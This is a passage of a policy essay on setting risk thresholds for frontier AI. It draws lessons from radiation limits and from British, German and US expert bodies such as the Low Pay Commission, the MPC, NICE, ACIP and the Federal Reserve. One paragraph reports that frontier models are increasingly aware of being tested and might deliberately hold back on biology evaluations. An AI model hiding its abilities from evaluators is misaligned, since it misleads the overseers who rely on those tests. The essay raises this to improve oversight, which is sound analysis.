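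The proposed next step is to ask panels of specialists to estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and to combine their answers in a way that shows the uncertainty. A commission could organise such panels more easily than a company could, since it would have no product to release. But estimates of events that have never happened would still be very hard to correct.

### A speed limit for automated AI research

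Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. A model would cross their threshold if a company's progress had been at least five times as fast as its past trend for three months or more. They chose this figure because it roughly fits the wording of all three companies' thresholds. Twice the normal speed for a year, as in Anthropic's threshold, adds one extra year of progress. Five times the normal speed for three months adds the same amount, since (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1.

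They measure progress with an index, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, that combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models improved by 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The models improved by another 16 points in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

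This is the most usable of the three results, because anyone with the scores and dates can check it. But it doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, and a company could stay under the threshold by delaying a release. It is also lenient. In those 134 days, Anthropic's models gained about seven months' more progress than the old trend would have produced, which many people would find alarming enough to justify a closer look.

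The threshold is lenient because it was built from rules the companies had already accepted. When the ICRP chose its limit for workers, it disregarded the doses employers were actually achieving, because it wanted to know what was tolerable. An AI commission could start from the companies' wording to get agreement quickly, but it would need to make its own judgement before calling the result a safety limit.

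### Where AI is harder to measure than radiation

Radiation researchers have measured harm at high doses and argue about how far to extrapolate downwards. AI researchers can observe the fraud and small attacks that today's models assist, but they have to extrapolate upwards to models that nobody has built. The harm observed at high doses of radiation limits how much harm researchers could have missed at low doses, but there is no similar limit on how much they could underestimate the harm from a more capable model.

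AI capability also has no unit like the sievert. Developers use test scores, which stop being informative once most models do well. One well-known set of cybersecurity exercises was no longer useful for measuring capability when leading models reached about 93 per cent. The ICRP could keep its worker limit in 2007 because its estimate of harm per sievert had barely changed in seventeen years, but an AI commission might have to replace its main test every year.

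Expected harm is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because by that measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss is no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. In the cyber calculation, almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from simpler crimes, such as phishing and attacks on small businesses. The worst type of attack, which compromises systems across a whole country and costs $10 billion, adds only $2.4 million to the total.

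That figure is so low because Anterola and colleagues assume that only 0.1 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed. If 10 per cent succeeded, the rate they assume for existing attackers, the total would rise by less than half of 1 per cent, but the yearly chance of an additional national disaster would rise from about 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 42. A commission that looked only at the total could easily miss this more important change, so it would need a separate limit on the chance of an extreme event.

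Only developers could supply some of the most important numbers. The multiplier for vetted users depends on how often people pass vetting with a false identity, how often users defeat the model's safeguards, and how many accounts criminals take over. Nuclear workers wear devices that record their doses, and an inspector can check the readings. An AI commission would need to see developers' records and also make its own attempts to get past the vetting.

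An AI model may behave differently in a test, whereas a radiation source gives off the same dose whether or not anyone is measuring it. According to Anterola and colleagues, developers' own reports on recent frontier models describe the models as increasingly aware of being tested. This awareness doesn't necessarily lower a model's score, but a model that recognised a biology trial might hold back, which could explain the drop for Opus 4.6. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake a successful attack. A commission could let one convincing success place a model above a threshold, but ask for several kinds of evidence before accepting that it was below.

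### The objection that nobody can estimate the risk

The industry's main objection to risk thresholds is that the estimates are too unreliable to use. If a reasonable change of method turns an estimate of $12 billion into $1.7 billion, an analyst's preference could lead to a company losing a product or the public losing protection. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* accepts much of this and adds that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. A developer could do so easily, because lowering its assumptions about attempts, success rate and damage by 30 per cent each would cut the estimate of expected harm by two-thirds, and no single assumption would look outrageous.

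A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes down a number. A capability threshold also depends on a belief about how much harm the capability would do, and leaving out the estimate makes that belief harder to challenge. The paper argues that stating the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

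Developers also argue that strict safeguards achieve little if their competitors don't adopt them. Google DeepMind's framework says its measures will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. This is a good reason for a company not to want a strict threshold that applies only to itself, but it also supports setting a common threshold for all developers.

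The ICRP has a partial answer to unreliable estimates. Its models of how radiation reaches each organ are quite uncertain, but it fixes their values by convention for regulatory purposes, so that two inspectors with the same readings calculate the same dose. It studies the uncertainty separately and occasionally revises the values. An AI commission could likewise publish standard figures for the number of attacks, the damage from each and the effect of each type of release. Developers could dispute those figures at the next review, but they couldn't substitute their own just before a release.

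Fixed figures would make the estimates consistent but not necessarily accurate, so a commission shouldn't block a model at $1.1 billion of expected harm and approve another at $0.9 billion. It could rely on the estimates for larger differences, such as the gap between publishing a model's weights and limiting it to vetted users. The estimates would also help the commission decide what to measure first. In the cyber calculation, it would start with how many criminals get through the vetting, since a tenfold error there is enough to reverse the verdict.

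## Why governments accept a number they could refuse

A commission could choose a sensible threshold and still achieve nothing if the government ignored it. British law has at least four ways to turn an expert body's number into policy, and they differ in how hard they make it for a minister to choose a different number.

### From advice to binding decision

The Low Pay Commission has the weakest legal position. Under the *National Minimum Wage Act 1998*, the business secretary can refuse its recommendations by giving Parliament reasons. Ministers had to consult the commission before making the first minimum wage regulations, but consultation has been optional since then. The Act says they "may at any time" refer a question to it, so a minister who expects unwelcome advice can legally choose not to ask for it.

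The Climate Change Committee advises on carbon budgets, which cap Britain's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the minister must take its advice into account before presenting a draft budget to Parliament, and must publish reasons for choosing a different level. This duty to explain resembles the one for the minimum wage, but here the minister can't skip the advice. The committee must also publish its advice, and its deadline falls six months before the minister's, so voters normally see the recommended figure first.

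Since April 2009, the health secretary has had to implement certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) in England, so far as is reasonably practicable. The regulation, *Obligation on the Secretary of State to ensure implementation of JCVI recommendations*, covers only new or changed national vaccination programmes, not vaccines for travel or work. The full committee must have made the recommendation in answer to a question from the health secretary, and an assessment must show that it is cost-effective. All the JCVI's other decisions are advisory, according to *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination*. Ministers can therefore avoid a binding recommendation by not asking for one, so an AI commission with a similar power would need to be able to start its own reviews.

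The MPC has the strongest position because its vote sets interest rates unless the Treasury uses its reserve power. According to the Bank of England, a Treasury observer can attend and speak at its meetings but cannot vote.

| Body | What a minister must do to get a different number | What happens if the minister does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low Pay Commission | Give Parliament reasons | The old minimum wage stays in force |
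| Climate Change Committee | Consider the advice and publish reasons | The minister breaks a duty to set a carbon budget |
| JCVI, on questions referred to it | Change the regulations, or show that implementation is not reasonably practicable | Patients can enforce the recommendation in law |
| MPC | Find "extreme economic circumstances" and win a vote in both Houses within 28 days | The committee's interest rate applies |

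What happens when a minister does nothing could matter a great deal for AI. Under the LPC's arrangement, a stricter threshold would have no effect until a minister acted, which would give developers a reason to encourage delay. A law could instead bring the threshold into force after, say, 60 days unless the minister refused it and publicly gave Parliament reasons.

### How often ministers have refused

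A body's legal position is a poor guide to how often ministers accept its numbers. Before 2009 the health secretary was free to reject the JCVI's recommendations, but "in practice he has always accepted them", according to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009* (2009). The department changed the law because patients already had a legal right to drugs approved by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, but had no such right to vaccines. Parliament could similarly start an AI commission as an adviser and make its thresholds binding once ministers were used to accepting them. Making them binding would be harder than it was for vaccines, though, because an AI threshold stops a company from selling a product, while a vaccine programme benefits voters.

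The LPC's record is nearly as good. Brown writes that the government accepted all the commission's major recommendations in its first ten years, with one significant exception. The commission wanted the full adult rate to start at 21, but ministers insisted on 22. They rejected this recommendation in at least seven successive reports before accepting it in 2010. Brown thought the refusal came to symbolise both the government's freedom to reject advice and the commission's independence.

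Governments have refused the commission's recommendations in a few smaller cases. The commission's first report led to a widely reported debate inside the government over the rate for 18- to 21-year-olds, according to Eurofound's *The National Minimum Wage* (1998). Ministers then set the youth rate at £3.00 instead of the recommended £3.20. In 2013 and 2015, they set the apprentice rate higher than the commission had proposed.

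All these refusals concerned young workers or apprentices, and ministers largely accepted the recommended main rate, which affects far more people. A likely reason for the early refusals, which Brown mentions, is that the Treasury was trying to reduce youth unemployment and feared the minimum wage would get in the way. Ministers were most willing to refuse a recommendation when it threatened one of their own policies. An AI commission should therefore expect the most resistance from a government that has promised to attract AI companies.

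Ireland has had its own Low Pay Commission since 2015. Before that, the minister only had to review the minimum wage "from time to time", according to Eurofound's *Minimum wage country profile for Ireland*. The commission now has to recommend a rate every year, and the Department of Enterprise's *Application of the SME Test* records that the government accepted its figure of €14.15 an hour for 2026. In July 2026 the commission recommended raising the rate by 79 cents. The minister could refuse, but ministers had always approved such recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Increase of 79c per hour to minimum wage recommended to Minister* (2026). The Irish Times' *Ibec asks Minister for Enterprise to reject proposed 79 cent increase* (2026) reported that Ibec, the employers' body, asked the minister to reject this one.

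The minister approved an increase in October. At almost the same time, the government dropped its 2029 date for introducing a higher "living wage", which it had already postponed from 2026. The enterprise department said this would give employers "certainty" (Ní Aodha, 2026, *'Donald Trump approach to policy'*). A government can therefore keep approving yearly increases while abandoning the goal they were meant to reach, and a count of accepted recommendations would not show this.

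### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole offered an explanation for this kind of deference in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. If the boss finds out, the boss picks. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests are similar enough for the boss to expect some benefit. If neither finds out, they choose none of the projects.

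Suppose a minister has a 10 per cent chance of working out the best minimum wage alone, and a commission has an 80 per cent chance. The minister will make an informed choice 10 per cent of the time, adopt the commission's proposal 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and leave the rate unchanged the remaining 18 per cent of the time. The commission therefore determines about seven in every eight changes to the rate, although the minister could legally overrule it every time.

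The model also implies a reason for ministers not to interfere. The more often a boss steps in, the less a subordinate gains from finding the answer, so the subordinate makes less effort. A minister who regularly rewrote the commission's figures would probably make it less careful.

This fits the LPC fairly well. Its research gave it information that the Treasury respected and did not have itself, and its mix of employers and unions reassured ministers that the commission's interests were not too far from their own.

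Ministers would be even less able to judge AI risk thresholds for themselves, but that might not give the commission real authority. If it depended on developers' own test reports, it would have the right to decide but, like an uninformed minister, could do little except accept what the companies proposed. Access to information could therefore matter more than the legal force of its recommendations. The *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Bank require banks and some other financial firms to hand over information it needs for monetary policy, and an AI commission would need at least as much power over developers.

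### Relief from a hard choice

Ministers may also defer because they would rather not choose. Margaret Beckett was the minister responsible for the minimum wage when the commission delivered its first report. In an account quoted by Rutter, she recalled persuading her colleagues to put it through "entirely un-amended". She said this was the straightforward political choice and spared the rest of the government from going through the figures.

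Her account is slightly too generous to the government, which did lower the youth rate and exclude 21-year-olds from the adult one. But her reasoning explains much of why governments accept the commission's number. Once one minister reopens a figure, every other minister with an interest in it can do the same. Ministers can avoid that by settling on the commission's number.

The commission also gives governments somebody to blame. The *Triennial Review of the Low Pay Commission (LPC)* (2013), by BIS, the business department of the time, collected the views of unions and employers. The TUC said that any rates the government proposed itself would attract "roars of protest". It added that in some countries where governments had more control, the largest increases came just before elections. The British Hospitality Association, whose industry employs many low-paid workers, attributed much of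 the lack of controversy, even when the minimum wage was rising sharply, to the commission's perceived independence.

The department consulted people who already dealt with the commission, including the commission's own members. Only about half replied, and none of them wanted to change the commission's structure. This is not a neutral sample, but the commission did have support from both sides of a dispute over pay. Its budget that year was just £827,000.

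An AI commission would relieve ministers of less than the Low Pay Commission does, because they can more easily avoid making the decision at all. Employers and workers expect a new minimum wage every April, so somebody has to name a figure. A minister can leave AI thresholds to the companies for years, and few voters will complain unless something goes badly wrong. A law requiring the government to set thresholds by a fixed date would force ministers to face an awkward decision, which would make a commission useful to them.

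### Advice that ministers want to hear

A high acceptance rate may mean only that a commission recommends what it expects ministers to accept. According to Brown, one of the three challenges the LPC faced from the start was to give advice the government would accept, because rejected advice would have damaged its authority. Ministers' special advisers sometimes let commissioners know what they wanted, though Brown thought the commission's way of reaching decisions largely neutralised this.

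*Fifteen years later* (Plunkett and Hurrell, 2013) described widespread support for the commission alongside persistent low pay. One in five British workers still earned less than £7.49 an hour, then two-thirds of the median, and the proportion had been rising. A commission that rarely asked for anything difficult would produce both results, but so would an honest one instructed to avoid job losses, as the LPC was.

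The dispute over 21-year-olds is the best evidence that the Low Pay Commission did not trim its recommendations to get them accepted. It kept making the same recommendation for years, whereas a body that cared mainly about its acceptance rate would have dropped it after one or two refusals.

The 2026 round is much harder to interpret. The commission paused the youth rate's convergence with the adult rate a month after the press reported that the prime minister was considering smaller increases for young workers. Cominetti had expected the commission to narrow the gap at least slightly. The weak job market for young workers was reason enough for the pause, but a commission trying only to please the prime minister would have done the same.

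It could be dangerous for an AI commission to trim its recommendations to what the minister will accept. Suppose its members think developers should add safeguards once a model succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts at a simulated attack, but expect the minister to refuse any threshold below 40 per cent. They recommend 40 and the minister accepts. The commission keeps a perfect acceptance record, but models that succeed in 30 per cent of attempts go on sale without the safeguards its members think necessary.

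Such a compromise might still be better than the alternative. If the companies' own threshold is 60 per cent, a recommendation of 40 that the government accepts protects people more than a recommendation of 20 that it rejects. But Parliament ought to know that the commission has compromised. Before any discussion with ministers, each commissioner could publish the threshold they would choose on the evidence alone. They could then explain why the commission's recommendation differed. Nobody should judge the commission by how often the government accepts its recommendations.

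### Why politicians gave up interest rates

Avoiding blame only partly explains why a government would give the MPC binding power when it could have asked for advice. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) provides the usual economic explanation, which Robert Barro and David Gordon developed in 1983. They showed that a politician who controls inflation can end up with too much of it without reducing unemployment.

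In a simple version of the model, the politician tries to minimise this loss:

½(π − π*)² + (λ/2)(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation, π* is the target, and πᵉ is the inflation that employers and workers expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms produce more. Each percentage point of surprise inflation raises output b per cent above its normal level. The politician wants output k per cent above normal and puts weight λ on output relative to inflation.

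Employers and workers agree on wages first, and the politician then chooses inflation. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to π equal to zero gives the politician's best choice:

(π − π*) + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

But employers and workers understand the politician's motives, so they expect the inflation that results. Setting πᵉ equal to π removes the surprise and leaves an inflation bias of π − π* = λbk. If λ is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 2, inflation will be one percentage point above target while output stays at its normal level.

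With a target of 2 per cent, the politician's position looks like this:

| | Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Output above normal (%) | Politician's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a promise that people believe | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Breaks a promise that people believe | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| People expect the promise to fail | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If people believe a politician's promise of low inflation, the politician is tempted to break it, because doing so cuts the loss from 1 to 0.67. Everyone can see this, so nobody believes the promise, and the loss rises to 1.5. The politician would do better by giving the decision to somebody who doesn't want output above its normal level, since k and the inflation bias would then both be zero.

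In principle, a government that would break its promise on inflation could also take back control of interest rates, so the economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem. But delegation makes the broken promise much more conspicuous. A chancellor who sets interest rates can present a cut before an election as ordinary judgement, whereas taking over from the MPC means declaring an economic emergency and asking Parliament to agree.

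### Inflation expectations before and after 1997

In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010), Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson tested whether investors believed the promise. They compared the yields on ordinary government bonds, which pay fixed amounts, with the yields on bonds whose payments rise with prices. The difference is the extra return investors want for expected inflation and for the risk of being wrong about it. By combining bonds of different lengths, the researchers isolated the extra return investors wanted for inflation many years ahead.

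They then looked at how this measure moved when new economic figures surprised investors. If people trust a central bank to bring inflation back to its target, a surprising figure today should have almost no effect on the inflation they expect in ten years. Before 1997, the British measure reacted strongly to such news. After the Bank of England gained control of interest rates, the reaction largely disappeared.

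Britain had had an inflation target since 1992, so the target alone had not been enough. The United States had an independent central bank but no official inflation target in the years studied, and its long-run measure kept moving in response to news. Sweden had both, and its results resembled Britain's after 1997. This suggests that independence works best with a clear public goal, although three countries are a small sample. An AI commission would similarly need both independence and a limit on risk set by the legislature.

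Other things changed in Britain in 1997. A new government had just won a large majority, and new pension rules encouraged funds to buy inflation-linked bonds. The extra demand could have changed the price of those bonds, but it doesn't easily explain why long-run expectations stopped reacting to news. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the reform made the inflation target more credible, though it doesn't show that the MPC's individual decisions were right.

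### The temptation to relax an AI threshold

A government could face a similar commitment problem when a domestic developer's model approaches a threshold. Suppose the developer can prepare adequate safeguards for £200 million if it starts early. If the safeguards aren't ready by the planned release date, enforcing the threshold will delay the product, costing the developer £500 million and the country as a whole £600 million. Releasing the model without safeguards would cause £400 million of expected harm.

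On the release date, a government that adds up these invented figures will relax the threshold, because £400 million is less than £600 million. A developer that foresees this has no reason to spend the £200 million on safeguards. If it had believed the threshold would hold, it would have spent the money to avoid losing £500 million, and the public would have avoided the harm.

This is closer to Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example than to their inflation example. A government says it won't build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, but people build there anyway because they expect it to give in once the houses exist. Similarly, a developer can make a threshold hard to enforce by reaching it unprepared.

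The comparison with inflation is limited because the politician in the inflation model ends up gaining nothing, while relaxing an AI threshold gets a useful product to customers sooner. The government might also have good new evidence that the threshold was too strict. A commission therefore needs to be able to loosen a threshold when the evidence changes, and the hard part is stopping ministers from loosening one because a particular company is in a hurry.

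Foreign competition is a bigger difficulty. If a developer abroad is about to release an equally capable model, holding back the domestic one may prevent only £100 million of harm instead of £400 million. An independent commission could then agree with the minister, for good reasons, that the domestic model should be released. Independence can help a government resist temptation at home, but it can't make other countries enforce the same threshold.

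AI policy also has no equivalent of the bond market. If investors think a chancellor will tolerate higher inflation, they demand higher interest on government debt, so the government starts paying for its decision almost immediately. If a minister relaxed an AI threshold, investors would probably respond first by bidding up the developer's shares. Any harm would come later, and mostly to people who had no part in the decision.

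The LPC shows that ministers can defer to a body without pressure from a bond market. Unions and employers study its recommendations every year and would complain loudly if ministers refused them. AI developers are already well organised, but the potential victims of AI are not. Insurers could raise the price of cover against cyberattacks, and foreign regulators could restrict a model they thought unsafe. Both would probably act too slowly, or care too little about one country's decision, to deter a minister facing a model release next week.

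The law would need some other way to deter ministers from loosening a threshold. It could require the minister, before Parliament votes on a looser threshold, to publish the commission's estimate of the extra risk, name the developers likely to benefit and disclose any meetings with them. Hospitals, banks and rival developers could then object before the model is released.

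## How deference ends

A government that has followed a commission for years can stop within weeks. It can set the number itself, take control of one input to the calculation, replace the commission's members, threaten them, or dismiss an adviser who speaks out. Between them, governments in Germany, Britain and the United States have tried all of these since 2009, with very different results.

### Germany's parliament sets the minimum wage

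Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour in 2015 and created a commission to recommend later increases. Unions and employers each nominate three voting members for five-year terms. The chair votes only if the two sides can't agree, and two academics advise without a vote. The government can adopt the commission's figure or leave the existing wage in place, but only parliament can choose a different figure.

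The Social Democrats won the 2021 election after promising a minimum wage of €12, and parliament made it law in June 2022. The rate rose that October from €10.45, an increase of almost 15 per cent. Employers' organisations objected that politicians had broken their promise to leave the rate to the commission. The government called the law a one-off and told the commission to make the next decision by June 2023.

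Until 2023 the commission had agreed unanimously on each increase. That year the chair sided with the employers, and together they outvoted the unions. They set the rate at €12.41 for 2024 and €12.82 for 2025, increases of a little over 3 per cent a year, when inflation was above 6 per cent. The unions complained that the majority had calculated the increase from the old rate of €10.45 rather than the €12 set by parliament. If so, the employers were winning back part of what they had lost in parliament.

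The commission has since recovered, though under some pressure. Early in 2025 it added a guideline of 60 per cent of median full-time pay to its rules, while the Social Democrats were campaigning for €15 and hinting at another law. That June it agreed unanimously on €13.90 for 2026 and €14.60 for 2027, according to noows' *Deutschland erhöht den Mindestlohn bis 2027 auf 14,60 Euro* (2025). The second step takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Mindestlohn-Erhöhung 2027*, and the two together raise the minimum wage by almost 14 per cent. Nobody outside the commission can tell how much of this increase came from the evidence rather than the threat of a law. The same doubt will apply to future decisions, because parties now know they can campaign on a figure, as Osborne discovered in Britain in 2015.

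### A trade deal raises the price of a year of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether medicines are worth their price to the health service in England. It compares a medicine's extra cost with the extra health it brings, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. For about two decades, NICE normally approved medicines that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per extra QALY, a range that grew out of its own early decisions.

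In December 2025 ministers agreed to raise that range to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a deal with the United States. President Trump had threatened heavy tariffs on imported medicines, and drug companies had cancelled or paused several investments in Britain. Britain also promised to pay about 25 per cent more for new medicines, and in return the United States agreed to exempt British medicines from the tariffs. Ministers had no legal power to set the range, so the health department proposed regulations that would let them direct NICE on it. NICE would still assess each medicine itself.

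In November 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reported an early estimate of the benefits by the drug industry's trade body. The people who lose are much harder to count, and they will never know that the threshold was the reason they went without care. In 2015 Karl Claxton and other economists at the University of York estimated that the health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. At that rate, if the budget is fixed, spending £1 million on a medicine at £35,000 per QALY gains about 29 QALYs and gives up about 77 elsewhere. Other economists dispute the York figure, but even at £25,000 per QALY the health service would give up 40 to gain 29.

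Ministers have also given NICE a new consideration, economic growth. The Department of Health and Social Care's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026), published in July, sets out how NICE should support it.

NICE still controls the methods, which can matter as much as the threshold. It recently adopted a new way of valuing quality of life, which it had been preparing for years. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the industry body, Lamb (2026) warned that the change could restrict medicines that improve patients' lives without prolonging them. Suppose a medicine costs £2,800 a year and the old method credits it with 0.1 QALYs, which makes £28,000 per QALY. If the new method credits it with only 0.08, the cost rises to £35,000 per QALY. The medicine was inside the old range and is now at the top of the new one, so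 its makers have gained nothing from the deal.

### Kennedy replaces the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC nearly always followed its advice, and federal law requires most health insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends. But the health secretary appoints the members and can dismiss them.

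On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He said the public had lost trust in the committee because of conflicts of interest. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom shared his doubts about vaccines. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez. She told senators that Kennedy had wanted her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. In December the committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn.

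The new members did not have much control either. In January 2026 the CDC cut the list of vaccines recommended for all children to resemble Denmark's. According to Techdirt, a technology news site very hostile to Kennedy, nothing suggested that the committee had asked for this.

Organisations of paediatricians and public health workers sued. In March a federal judge suspended both the appointments and the new schedule because Kennedy had not followed legally required procedures (Techdirt, 2026, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*). This stopped Kennedy's committee but did not bring back the old one. The government appealed. At a hearing in October its lawyer argued that the committee could no longer meet, since a court might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ.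 Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that the appeal judges seemed puzzled by the order, and that one of them could not tell what legal authority it rested on.

Other institutions partly filled the gap. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and several north-eastern states set up a similar group. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule. The main insurers' association promised that its members would cover every vaccine on the old list until the end of 2026. Some states also rewrote laws that would otherwise have automatically adopted whatever ACIP's new members recommended. Automatic adoption had protected the committee's advice from politicians for decades, but once Kennedy had chosen the members, it gave his views the same force.

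### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has much stronger legal protection. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". They vote on interest rates with five presidents of regional reserve banks, whom the US president does not appoint.

Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates. In April, shares, the dollar and government bonds all fell as he attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and a day later he said he had no intention of firing Powell. In August he became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to fire a governor. He cited claims that the governor, Lisa Cook, had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denied it and sued.

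In January 2026 the Justice Department served subpoenas on the Fed in a criminal investigation of Powell's testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas in March, finding "essentially zero evidence" of a crime and plenty of evidence that the subpoenas' main purpose was to make Powell give in or resign (Mallin, 2026, *Judge blocks DOJ subpoenas involving Fed Chair Jerome Powell*). The department dropped the investigation in April. By then a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, had vowed to block Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, until the investigation ended. Tillis's vote alone could deadlock the committee that had to approve Warsh (Fortune, 2026).

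In June, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that governors are entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so before the president decides whether to remove them. It also held that "cause" must be something substantial, because otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext and governors would vote with that in mind. But the vote was only five to four, and *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that a footnote left Trump free to try again with proper notice.

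In October President Trump set up a committee to investigate the Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026)). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and a federal agency head he appointed. In November Cook refused to attend a hearing planned for December, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)).

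None of this has given Trump the interest rates he wanted. In June 2026 the Fed, now under Warsh, voted 12–0 against a cut (Kuttner, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*). In September it raised rates for the first time in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*.

When a president does succeed in swaying the Fed, the result can harm the economy. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Many of these contacts were surely innocent, since a president may just want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore focused on late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the next year's election and met the Fed's chair, Arthur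 Burns, 17 times in each of two consecutive quarters.

Drechsel estimates that political pressure that adds ten contacts in a quarter lowers interest rates by one percentage point at first and raises prices by about 4 per cent after several years. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would add about 17 contacts and leave prices roughly 7 per cent higher (1.7 × 4). Output and unemployment hardly change. The inflation model in the previous section predicts this combination when people expect a politician's promise to fail. Drechsel also finds that pressure raises expected inflation more than an ordinary rate cut does.

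The method assumes that pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices at first, so the findings are how much prices rise, how long the rise lasts and the lack of extra output. The 7 per cent figure is also hard to apply to Trump, who has relied more on public attacks and legal threats than on private meetings, and whose pressure the Fed has mostly resisted.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises the home secretary on how to classify illegal drugs. Class A carries the heaviest penalties and Class C the lightest. Ministers must consult the council before changing a classification, but they can ignore its recommendations. In January 2009 they moved cannabis from Class C to Class B against its advice, and a few weeks later they rejected its recommendation to move ecstasy from Class A to Class B.

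The council's chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt, kept arguing in public. In one article he compared ecstasy with horse riding, estimating that riding caused serious harm about once in every 350 rides and ecstasy once in every 10,000 uses. In a lecture published that October, he said that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, and he criticised the decision to reclassify cannabis. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days, saying that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy.

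Several members of the council resigned in protest, and Nutt founded an independent committee on drugs. In 2010 the government published principles promising advisers academic freedom and the right to disagree in public. But the dismissal didn't change policy. Later governments kept cannabis in Class B, and a 2011 law removed the requirement for the council to include experts from particular scientific fields. In 2023 ministers banned nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, against the council's advice. Governments still consult the council, but they don't defer to it on the drugs that voters care about.

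### What protected some bodies

| Body | How members could lose their seats | Who resisted | Immediate cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission | Terms end after five years; unions and employers choose most replacements | Employers | A public vote in parliament |
| NICE | Ministers didn't need to remove anybody | Some health economists | A larger medicines bill |
| ACIP | Dismissal by the health secretary | Doctors, insurers, some states, a court | Lawsuits and rival recommendations |
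| Federal Reserve | Removal for cause, after notice and a chance to respond | Courts, investors, a Republican senator | Falling markets |
| UK drugs council | Dismissal by the home secretary | Scientists | Resignations and bad publicity |

Fixed terms protected members only where the law also limited dismissal. ACIP's members had fixed terms, but Kennedy dismissed all of them in one day. Under the German rules, by contrast, a government that dismissed the union members would receive replacements from the same unions.

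The most useful allies had some power of their own. Tillis had a vote that the White House needed, the judges could block a dismissal, and investors could sell. Nutt's supporters had good arguments and wide press coverage, but the home secretary could wait for both to fade. The states and insurers that opposed Kennedy were in between, because they could not restore the committee but could keep vaccines available to many people who wanted them.

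NICE lost control of its threshold with very little resistance. The companies that gained were few and well organised, whereas the patients who lost were scattered and couldn't be identified. A looser AI threshold would distribute gains and losses in the same way.

### When a government is right to overrule experts

In a democracy, voters have to be able to change a policy they dislike, including one that experts chose. The German law is probably the best example. The commission had to weigh workers' protection against jobs and fair competition, and no research could show how much weight each deserved. A party put €12 in its manifesto, won the election and passed the law in public. Employers could hardly say after that that voters had no say in the figure, though they could still argue that it was too high.

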